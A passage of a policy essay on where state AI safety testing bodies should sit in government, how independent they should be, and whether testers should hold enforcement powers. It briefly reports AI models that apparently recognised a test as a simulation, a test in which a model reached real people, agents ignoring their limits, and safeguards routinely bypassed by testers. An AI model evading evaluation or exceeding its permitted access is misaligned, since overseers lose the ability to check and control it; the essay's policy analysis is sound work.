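Lending testers to a regulator works only if the regulator has someone who can use the test after the team leaves. The institute and the regulator also need a written agreement for busy periods. When a developer offers two weeks of access to an unreleased model, the institute will want its testers back, and without an agreement the regulator's project will probably stop.

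## What difference does the host ministry or agency make?

A safety body's host ministry or agency provides its testers with salaries, computers and security clearances, even when they are on loan to a health regulator. Hosts differ widely in how easily they can provide these. Each host also has its own purpose, such as promoting trade or defending the country, and the safety body competes with that purpose for money and attention.

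### What the host controls

Pay and hiring rules matter a great deal to a body that competes with AI companies for staff. The US center has to follow federal pay rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill on the center's future, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside those rules, on salaries as high as the vice president's. Companies would still pay senior researchers far more. But 15 people would be a real addition to the center, which has less than a third of the UK institute's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Clearance rules can also shut out foreign researchers, whom a university can usually hire.

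The host's financial rules affect where the money comes from and how fast the body can spend it. The US center has supplemented its $10 million a year with a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. That gives it about $15 million for 2026, by Transformer's count. Purchasing rules can matter as much as the budget. If a team with two weeks' access to a model found that it needed more computing power or an outside red-teaming firm, a host that takes two months to approve a contract would approve it too late.

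Some hosts own equipment that an AI safety body would otherwise have to rent. The US Department of Energy has supercomputers at its national laboratories, while most ministries have nothing comparable.

A body that handles secret information needs cleared staff, secure rooms and the trust of the intelligence agencies. Its host can provide these or arrange them through partners. When Britain refocused its institute on security in February 2025, the government told Parliament that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute belonged to a science ministry at the time, so a body can have close ties to the security services without being part of them.

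Companies will also tell a tester more if they trust its host not to use the results against them. NIST has an advantage here because it does not regulate anyone.

The host's habits have a limited influence on what a body publishes. NIST routinely releases drafts for comment, and in November 2026 it was still doing so for guidance on how to test. But in June the Trump administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments of particular companies' models, according to Transformer.

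The effect of the host's own mission is the hardest to observe. It may determine whether the safety body fills its next vacancy with a tester or a trade specialist, and outsiders rarely learn that anyone made such a choice.

### Five kinds of host

The British and American entries in this table describe the position in autumn 2026. The others describe what each government set up at launch, in 2024 or January 2025.

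| Kind of host | Case | What the government wanted | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government | UK: Cabinet Office | AI strategy and faster adoption of AI, led from the centre | Contact with the prime minister and every department | Disruption when a prime minister reorganises |
| Standards agency | US: NIST | One contact in government for companies on testing | Measurement experts and no regulatory role | Low rank when officials decide about a particular model |
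| Public technical agency | Japan: Information-technology Promotion Agency | A national hub for work on AI safety | Shared ground for many ministries | Little power to settle their disagreements |
| Public technical agency | Korea: Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | A hub for research with companies and universities | Engineers and laboratories already in place | A host whose main job is developing technology |
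| University | Singapore: Nanyang Technological University | Joint work by the country's researchers and scientific advice for officials | Freedom to hire and publish | Distance from secrets and from decisions |
| Network | France: INESIA | Combined expertise of existing agencies | Little to build from scratch | Members with other duties |
| Network | India: IndiaAI Mission and universities | Research suited to India's languages and conditions | Many research groups at modest cost | A hub with limited control over their work |

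Japan and Korea chose quite different public technical agencies to host their institutes. Japan's host already worked on information security and computing skills, which suited an institute that mostly writes guides and coordinates ministries.

Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a big research organisation that develops telecommunications and AI technology. The institute can draw on ETRI's engineers, but researchers there normally build their careers by inventing things, and checking someone else's model may earn them less credit. The institute also has to leave enforcement of Korea's AI law to the science ministry.

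A university is probably the easiest place to publish an embarrassing result, since an academic does not need a minister's permission. But access is harder, because a developer has less reason to give an unreleased model to a university than to a government that might one day regulate it, and university staff seldom have security clearances. Singapore's choice of a university therefore suits a body that works on methods and can test them on publicly available models, but it would be a poor fit for the UK institute's cyber work.

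France formed INESIA by linking existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national laboratory for measurement and testing. Each keeps its own staff, equipment and clearances. This approach is quick and cheap, and it avoids the duplication a new agency would bring. The drawback would appear when work is urgent. If a developer offered France two weeks with an unreleased model, several organisations would have to agree on what other work each would set aside, and none of them exists mainly to test frontier AI.

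India's network is looser because its members are mostly universities. Its hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that also subsidises computing and supports start-ups. The universities can study how AI systems fail in Indian languages, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do. But research groups follow their own interests, and a hub that mainly distributes projects cannot easily organise them into a testing team.

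### Britain moves its institute to the centre

The UK's AI Security Institute spent its first years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department, then little more than three years old. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, while telecommunications, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the institute.

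The AI Taskforce of 2026, which sets the government's overall direction on AI, is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce that grew into the institute. It belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created to combine No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Ollie Ilott, a director general in the civil service, leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

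When the UK government announced the move, it wrote about the urgent need to spread AI through the civil service and about the growth, prosperity and better public services that AI could bring. It did not argue that the move would make AI safer. The institute seems to have moved because the rest of AI policy was moving.

Being at the centre should still help, because the institute's technical findings can bear on hospitals, power stations, the police and the armed forces, and the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate departments. It has made plans that no science ministry could have made alone. In October it announced work by the institute and the NCSC on how the state should respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) also describes plans to examine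 how operators of essential services should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

The same announcement gives a reason for keeping adoption and safety together. Two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in the state's systems. Officials who run such pilots learn what the models can do in practice, and can share that with the institute's testers.

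It is less clear that the institute needed a new host to have influence, since its people already gave it connections while it was part of DSIT, the science ministry. Before the move, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Transformer reported that the institute had also recruited an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, while it was still part of DSIT.

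Critics mostly object to the cost of the upheaval. Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost working time. DSIT had struggled for influence at first but was just beginning to work well. It could also consider AI together with other new technologies and digital government, which now belong to different departments.

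Dunlop doubts that the centre of government is as powerful as it looks. The Government Digital Service once sat in the Cabinet Office too, and struggled to modernise other departments from there. Penketh explains in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet but has to work across the Cabinet Office and the business department. Neither department hosts the Digital Service or the government's own AI incubator.

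*Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, published by the defence and security think tank RUSI, suggests, however, that people who work on online safety may welcome having one fewer department to deal with.

Dunlop's cost estimate covers reorganisations of whole departments, and nobody has published one for the institute. The institute published tests of new models after the move, so the reorganisation did not stop its work. But it had also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident with Claude Mythos 5, so any delay that autumn could have come from either the move or the pause.

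### Should the US center leave NIST?

NIST was a natural first host for the American center because its staff know how to measure things and get companies to agree on a method. The center can ask them for help with both.

But NIST is far removed from the people who decide what happens to a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center had apparently tested the technology only days before the technology went offline, and officials reportedly briefed the center's director, Chris Fall, on what it could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. Senior White House officials, the treasury secretary and several business leaders fought over the decision. The center had equally little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

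The center had little say even though it was part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, the department that formally took the decision. So poor access to technical facts was not the main problem. The center's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, and other officials with strong views could reach the secretary or the president much faster.

The chain of command became shorter by accident in July, when Fall resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run the center. A host that can lend a leader at short notice is useful, but Raman also has the rest of NIST to manage. More recently, officials at the center were asked to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press (republished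 by ABC News).

#### What the bill would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the center in NIST but try to make up for the center's low rank. The director would have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through NIST or the commerce secretary.

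The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current appropriation, for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. The center would get no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years. The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill says the commerce secretary "may" study whether the center should leave NIST, so the study is optional, although Transformer writes that the bill "calls for" it. The House Science Committee (2026) kept that wording in the version it adopted. The study would compare the merits of moving the center to another Commerce agency or making it a separate agency within the department, and would recommend what funding and powers it should have. The bill does not mention Energy, Defense or State as possible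 host departments.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with support from both parties, and the House Science Committee passed it 29 to 0 on 25 June. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research. They withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments, so the bill leaves the center's focus on security largely intact.

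Money was the main difficulty. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 specially paid experts. The committee's chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center might need even more than the amendments offered. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House procedure that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

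The last step listed in the American Institute of Physics' record, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is the committee vote. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed the bill as in committee in late August. Neither record shows a vote by the full House. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

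#### Commerce, Energy, Defense or State

The smallest change would be to make the center a separate office or agency within Commerce, as a draft called the Great American AI Act would do. The center's director would no longer have to go through NIST, and its agreements with companies could continue much as before. It might also work more closely with the part of Commerce that runs export controls, whose head took part in the Mythos discussions. But it would lose daily contact with NIST's measurement and standards staff, and a small new agency would need its own lawyers, accountants and personnel office, which is a serious expense on a budget of $20 million.

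Some legislators have considered moving the center out of the Commerce Department altogether, according to two people who spoke to Transformer about talks in the House Science Committee. The legislators worry that a department devoted to economic growth could clash with a center devoted to safety.

The Department of Energy has the best practical case for hosting a center. It already handles nuclear secrets, and it has a large scientific workforce, large computers and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A center there could study a model's knowledge of weapons without first having to find cleared experts and a secure machine. The agreement is also a complication, because it gives the department its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

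The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, knows the most about military uses of AI and can protect secrets. But its National Security Agency already leads classified measurement of models' cyber abilities. If the center moved there, one department would control both sets of tests, and no civilian body would be well placed to notice a mistake. Foreign standards committees might also be slower to adopt a method from a military agency.

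The main argument for putting the center in the State Department is that American testers need agreements with other countries' institutes, and one day perhaps with China, and diplomats could help with these. But the department has no obvious place for a team that needs powerful computers and engineers. The center could get diplomatic help by borrowing a diplomat, which would be far easier than building a laboratory at State.

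The same reasoning weakens the case for the other moves. The center already develops methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, and it could get access to a supercomputer or a cleared weapons expert through a written agreement, without moving its staff. Moving would make more sense if agencies refused to share, or if the center's findings were still ignored after its director had won a formal place in the discussions. *H. R. 8516* (2026), another bill, which Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in April, would also keep the center in NIST. Transformer expects no move soon.

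### Can a ministry for growth host a safety body?

The worry about Commerce is reasonable, because an official whose success depends on investment has a motive to play down a finding that might frighten investors. But a safety body can still work in such a ministry. The UK institute did much of its best-known work, including the tests that found weaknesses in GPT-5, in DSIT, which also existed to promote growth and innovation. The safety reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but, as Transformer points out, none from the US center.

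The two ministries for growth hosted very different bodies. The British body had almost six times the money, far more staff and stronger political backing. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, but they are enough to show that a ministry for growth can host an effective safety body.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that such a ministry can change what a safety body works on. The US center has to oppose foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American companies, which takes staff time away from testing. In Britain, ministers announced the institute's narrower scope in 2025 as part of a plan to "unleash growth". Neither case shows an official suppressing a result to protect an investment, which would be much stronger evidence but also much harder to find.

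Moving the institute out of a business ministry would not remove the conflict either. Burnham's AI Taskforce has growth among its aims, so the institute remains close to people who want AI to spread. The Energy and Defense departments want to use powerful models themselves. A department that buys AI may be a better host than one that promotes it, because a buyer suffers when a product fails and so has a reason to hear about problems early. That advantage disappears if the department has already staked its reputation on the purchase.

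Defenders of business ministries reply that closeness to industry brings access to models. The US center's experience gives this some support. As part of the Department of Commerce, it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and later made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may find it easier to start talking to a department that also helps them export.

But the UK institute got at least as much access while it was building close ties to the intelligence services, so companies do not seem to insist on a purely commercial host. Companies also benefited from cooperating, because the institute's testers were good at finding faults that developers could fix before release. Despite its good relations with developers, the institute lost access for 17 days in September 2026, when the White House intervened. By 12 October it was testing the latest models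 again, which the Cabinet Office said followed work with developers and the US government.

Access of this kind also comes with limits on how the information can be used, whichever ministry arranges it. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the US center could not publish information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent, and no American government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would probably share more on those terms, but if the center learned from a developer's records that a model was unsafe, it might be unable to tell the public why.

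## How far should it stand from ministers and presidents?

When people call a safety body independent, they may mean that it chooses its own tests, that it publishes what it finds, or that ministers cannot easily sack its director or cut its budget. A body can have one of these freedoms without the others. In the summer of 2026 the US center kept testing frontier models much as before, according to two people who spoke to Transformer, although the Trump administration had stopped it from publishing its reports on them.

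A state AI safety body can't choose its tests with complete freedom, because the government sets its mandate and developers decide whether to hand over unreleased models. Within those limits, it is free to choose if its staff can pick a subject without first considering whether a minister will like the answer. The freedom to publish matters most when a result embarrasses someone, such as a developer or a department that has just bought the developer's product. Secure leadership and funding support both freedoms, because a director who could lose the job over a finding has a reason to soften it or avoid the test.

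Neither the US center nor the UK institute has much legal protection for its independence. The Associated Press called the center "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but it is a unit of NIST and no law sets out its present duties. The British government announced its institute in a policy paper. The AI Security Institute has described itself on its website as a directorate, which is an ordinary division of a government department.

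### The US center in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, a Commerce Department adviser who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him the same month.

The White House may also have begun to help run the center that spring. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly invited two White House officials to co-manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from a report by the news website The Information.

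In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

The ban does not seem to have stopped every assessment. The center's page on NIST's website lists one of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the center probably published the assessment in the second half of June or later. Either the ban came late in June or it did not cover Chinese models, which an American administration has little reason to protect from criticism. NIST also kept publishing guidance on how to test. The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported on 8 November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", because the public has mainly lost the center's reports on American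 models.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet, so the resignation is weak evidence of a quarrel. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November the head of NIST was still doing the job.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House did not publish its new testing framework either (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

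On 12 October Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

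All these accounts of the new reporting lines rest on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The accounts agree that the center was moving closer to the president, but it is unclear from them how formal the arrangement was or whether the three officials had moved.

In 2026 the center lost much of its freedom to publish, and its director's job was no longer secure. Its budget held steady because Congress sets it, and there is no public evidence that an official changed a test result.

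### The letter to the British prime minister

The UK institute has been close to prime ministers from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, Jade Leung worked for both the institute and the prime minister.

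That closeness looked less certain when Andy Burnham was about to take over. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November he evidently did. On Saturday 28 November he telephoned or met Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated their four-page letter to Burnham the next day. On the Monday he quoted it to a committee of MPs, and his office published it that afternoon.

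The directors warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, The Straits Times reported. As a result, they wrote, the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". They acknowledged that their forecast that AI could outrun human control was uncertain. Their criticism of present safety methods deserves more weight than that forecast, because testing safeguards is part of the institute's work and nobody has a good record of forecasting how fast AI will improve itself.

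The Prime Minister's Office did not explain why Burnham wanted the letter made public, but the timing suggests that he wanted a warning from the government's own experts to help him make the case for two plans he announced the same day. The first is a "Manchester Compact", an agreement on AI safety that he wants the G20 countries to reach while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. The second is a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

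The letter therefore shows that the institute can give a prime minister alarming advice about the industry, at least when he is willing to hear it. Advice about the government itself would be a harder test. If the institute found that AI agents used across the civil service often ignored their limits, the officials deciding whether to publish would be judging their own programme, because the Cabinet Office both hosts the institute and is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector.

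Access to Burnham quickly brought the institute attention and work. Within about a day of the letter's date, the institute's judgement had reached the prime minister, MPs and the public. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

It is harder to show that access led to more funding. The Budget had already put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so the letter cannot have caused it. The government has not said how much of that will go to the institute.

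A prime minister's support also has limits abroad. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Burnham could raise the matter with Washington, which the director of an arm's-length agency could hardly do, but he could not order an American company to cooperate.

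A body with access to the prime minister will not necessarily give Parliament the same attention. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, asked in July to meet the institute. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete asking for the meeting to be arranged urgently and complaining that its request had not been confirmed for almost two months. The government had abolished the institute's host department in July, so confusion may be as good an explanation for the delay as reluctance. Even so, a body with a duty to report to Parliament would have found it harder to leave MPs waiting.

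### The case for distance

The main argument for distance from ministers and presidents is that people report bad news more freely to someone who cannot punish them. Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public.

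The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how a tester can lose trust even if it never alters a result. If the center reports a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, readers may suspect that the White House wanted that result, and they may suspect that praise for a rival's model is a favour. The center's staff could run both tests perfectly and still convince no one, particularly if the evidence is secret. Foreign governments that might otherwise rely on American results would have the same doubt.

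Insecure leadership also makes recruitment harder. A researcher considering leaving an AI company to become director will know that Burns lasted four days, and that a former employer may be held against them politically. That probably narrows the field to people who already work in government or have never worked for an unpopular company, and many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for one.

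Distance from ministers does not make an institute less dependent on AI developers. An arm's-length institute would still need their permission to test unreleased models, and its staff might still hope to work for them. It might even be more dependent on their goodwill, because companies could worry less about offending it than about offending a prime minister.

Candour does not always require distance from ministers, either. The UK institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks, and it admitted that its own test of Claude Mythos 5 had reached real people. It did both while part of a government that wanted good relations with AI companies. This is reasonable evidence that a unit close to ministers can be frank about the industry and its own mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how frank it could be about ministers.

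### The case for closeness

Those who want a safety body close to political leaders can point out that the US center had little say over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models when it was further from the president. The Associated Press reports the view that moving the center's staff closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

An official who works beside Kratsios or Cairncross could plausibly gain prominence, because they can correct a technical mistake before a decision, whereas a report from NIST may arrive afterwards. But the official may gain this influence without the center gaining any. Moving three senior people would give the White House better advisers, but the center is small, so losing them would hurt its testing and weaken the evidence those advisers use.

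The center's annual allocation had not yet risen when the Associated Press reported on the new arrangement. The British institute's larger budget is more encouraging, but three successive prime ministers have supported the institute, and it had strong technical results to show them. A president who takes a hands-off approach to AI safety may see little reason to spend more on an office just because it has moved closer.

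Closeness to ministers is most useful in an emergency or when the evidence is secret. If testers discover that a model can hack into power stations, they need to reach someone who can call the company and alert the operators the same day. They may also need to describe a weakness that should stay secret until engineers have fixed it. An independent board that meets once a month doesn't help with either task, although an arm's-length body could arrange a direct line to the prime minister for such cases.

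Influence that depends on one leader can also disappear with that leader. In 2026 Burnham went from treating AI as a minor subject to chairing a committee on it within about five months. His successor could lose interest just as quickly, and a body whose authority came mainly from Burnham's attention would lose much of that authority.

### What each design protects

Governments have more choices than a unit in a ministry or an independent agency. In Britain, an executive agency is legally part of a department but has its own chief executive, accounts and annual plan. Britain often counts such agencies as arm's-length bodies, but the table below uses that term only for bodies that also have their own board, as in the Tony Blair Institute's proposed design. A statutory body is one whose existence and duties Parliament or Congress has written into law. Most strong designs have both a statutory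 basis and a board.

| Design | Choice of tests | Publication | Leadership and budget | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry | Depends on ministers' restraint | Ministers can stop it unless a rule prevents them | Weak | Unwelcome findings may never become public |
| Executive agency | Chief executive decides within an agreed plan | Safer if the agreement with the ministry covers it | Own accounts, but ministers can close it | Separate management, with little extra legal protection |
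| Arm's-length body | Board decides within the terms of its funding | Usually strong | Board protects the director, but ministers control the money | Slower access to ministers and secrets |
| Body set up by statute | As free as the law makes it | Strongest if the law requires publication | Hard to abolish, but the budget can still fall | Slow to create and to change |

An executive agency has little protection from ministers. In August 2020, during the pandemic, British ministers announced the end of Public Health England, which had this status, without needing Parliament to pass a law first. An AI institute set up as an executive agency would gain a clearer budget and more control over hiring, but ministers could abolish it in the next reorganisation.

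A separate board gives more protection, but a government can still threaten the body's funding. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees, but it relies heavily on public funds. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed it to concentrate on defence and security and raised the possibility of reviewing its funding. Its chief executive announced her resignation in September. A government is entitled to decide what research it pays for, but a testing body that lost its grant for choosing the wrong subject would have little real independence. A budget fixed for several years would reduce this risk.

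A good statute can protect all three freedoms. The law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, "complete discretion" over how it does that work. It also requires the office to publish its forecasts, and the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. An AI institute with similar terms could publish a damaging test result without asking the prime minister. Parliament would still have to write exceptions for secrets and dangerous details, and someone other than the minister would have to check that officials did not abuse those exceptions.

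American law offers less security to the person in charge. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, partway through her four-year term. The bureau went on publishing. Transformer argues that writing the US center's role into law would help to insulate it from politics and attract staff. A law would probably help the center survive, but it would do less for a director whom the president could still remove.

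Legislation takes time, and a detailed mandate can go out of date. The UK institute has changed its priorities several times since 2023 without waiting for Parliament. A 2023 law listing the dangers to test might have left out some of the agent behaviour that caused alarm in 2026. Lawmakers can avoid this by defining the purpose broadly and leaving the choice of tests to the institute.

A government that wants to keep its testers close to ministers can still protect the publication of their results fairly easily. British government statisticians work inside departments, but they announce release dates in advance, and ministers normally see the figures no more than 24 hours early. A safety institute could similarly publish a summary of each test within, say, 30 days of a model's release, leaving out dangerous details and briefing the prime minister on them privately. The Associated Press draws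 an American comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is part of the Department of Transportation and shares its crash-test data with the public.

Such a rule needs someone outside the ministry to complain when officials break it. The UK Statistics Authority does this for official figures and reports to Parliament. In the US center's case, Congress asked questions only about two months after the reports stopped, and no rule had required the administration to publish them. If the law had set a deadline, members could have pointed to a missed report on a named model within weeks. A legal deadline would not make the director's job safer, but it would make it much harder to silence the center unnoticed.

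## Does the power to enforce help or harm testing?

A government needs legal power over companies to make a developer hand over a model or repair a fault. A rule requiring the government to publish its test results does not provide that power. Many people in Britain want the state to have it, but they disagree about whether the testers should hold it.

Britain began testing AI models without enforcement powers. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, told MPs the following week that the agreement was not a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

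### The case for keeping them apart

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) appeared while the government was drafting an AI bill. It recommends that Parliament turn the UK institute into an independent arm's-length body with no regulatory role.

The Tony Blair Institute did want enforcement, noting that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes that nobody monitors or enforces. Under its plan, the UK institute would report publicly on whether developers followed the rules, and existing regulators would punish breaches. Until Parliament settled who should regulate frontier AI, ministers might impose penalties based on the UK institute's evidence. One suggested model was the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent of the health department and only produces guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds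 the regulatory powers.

The argument for separating testing from enforcement depends mostly on trust, because developers may share more with a body that cannot punish them. They have given the UK institute access to versions of their models with the safety filters off, which a law might not have required. Clifford described the early access agreements as very complex because of commercial secrets and security. A company's lawyers would probably be more cautious about such an agreement if the other side could fine the company.

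This is plausible, but the Tony Blair Institute gives no example of a tester that lost access after it gained powers. Its contributors included a co-founder of Anthropic and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. They should know how developers would react to a regulator, but it would also regulate their own companies.

The plan also undermines its own argument, because if ministers can punish a developer on the institute's evidence, the developer has nearly as much reason to be guarded as if the institute imposed the fine itself. Giving the two jobs to separate bodies will not protect candour unless a rule limits what information they share.

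Scientists may also report more freely when their findings don't decide whether a developer is penalised. The UK institute admitted that GPT-6 Astra might have recognised its test as a simulation. In a penalty case, the developer's lawyers would use that admission to challenge the finding. A scientist who expects this may leave out doubts, or publish only what can be proved.

The aftermath of the Mythos 5 incident gives this argument some support. The institute published its account on 4 August 2026, within weeks of the test, even though the account revealed that the institute had chosen to leave internet access on. Anthropic published a study of its model's behaviour in October. If the institute had been able to fine Anthropic, the company would have had an obvious defence in the institute's decision to leave access on, and both sides would have had reason to disclose less.

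A tester without powers has a different reason to hold back, because it needs access to the developer's next model. When the UK institute changed its name in 2025, the AI Now Institute argued in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". There is no public evidence that the UK institute has softened a result to keep a company happy, but outsiders would struggle to detect slightly gentler wording or a skipped test.

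The last argument for separation is that legal procedure slows tests down. A regulator that wants to fine a company usually has to present its accusation, hear the reply and keep records that will survive an appeal. A tester who has access to a model for two weeks has little time for this. But most of these duties apply to imposing the penalty, so a regulator could test first and open a case later. It would still have to treat casual conversations with the developer's engineers as possible evidence, which would make those conversations less useful.

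### The case for joining them

The campaign group ControlAI wants the UK institute to become the regulator. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk. Cloud providers and data centres would need one above a certain computing speed, and companies would need one to build applications on a licensed model. A new AI Security Board could order the shutdown of a model.

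The regulator would also ban certain abilities in models of any size. For example, it would forbid AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems. Leading developers already use AI to build their next models, so the regulator would be in conflict with them from the start. That conflict may be justified if the danger is as great as ControlAI believes, but the regulator's staff would then have to ask the same companies for help with testing.

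ControlAI bases its case on the risk of human extinction and the lack of binding rules, and does not discuss how its plan would affect testing. It adds that the government had already promised to give the institute a statutory basis. That is a much smaller step than ControlAI proposes, because a statute can create a purely advisory body, such as the National Data Guardian.

The case for combining testing and enforcement is stronger when it starts from the weakness of voluntary testing. A tester without power sees only what the developer shows it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. It drafted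 its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR disclosed all of this, and Anthropic's figures may well be right. But METR could not have demanded the result of a test that Anthropic had left out. According to Liam Byrne's transcript, the MP complained to the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A regulator could have a right to see the redacted passages, even if it had to keep them secret.

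If a tester has no power to enforce, its findings may also have no effect. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that testers found in GPT-5, but companies have good reason to fix a fault when the repair is cheap and does not delay a launch. The UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and developers have released those systems anyway. Some of the remaining weaknesses may have been tolerable, but the developers alone made that judgement.

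The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee therefore wants new statutory powers. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that another parliamentary committee called for an oversight body with enforcement powers.

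Finally, a regulator without testers cannot judge the evidence it receives. If a developer sends it 300 pages of results, for example, someone has to notice whether the agent had too little computing power to show what it could do. This is a good reason for a regulator to have testers, but a weaker reason to turn the UK institute into the regulator, because a regulator could hire its own testers or borrow the institute's.

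### What economists and aviation regulators learned

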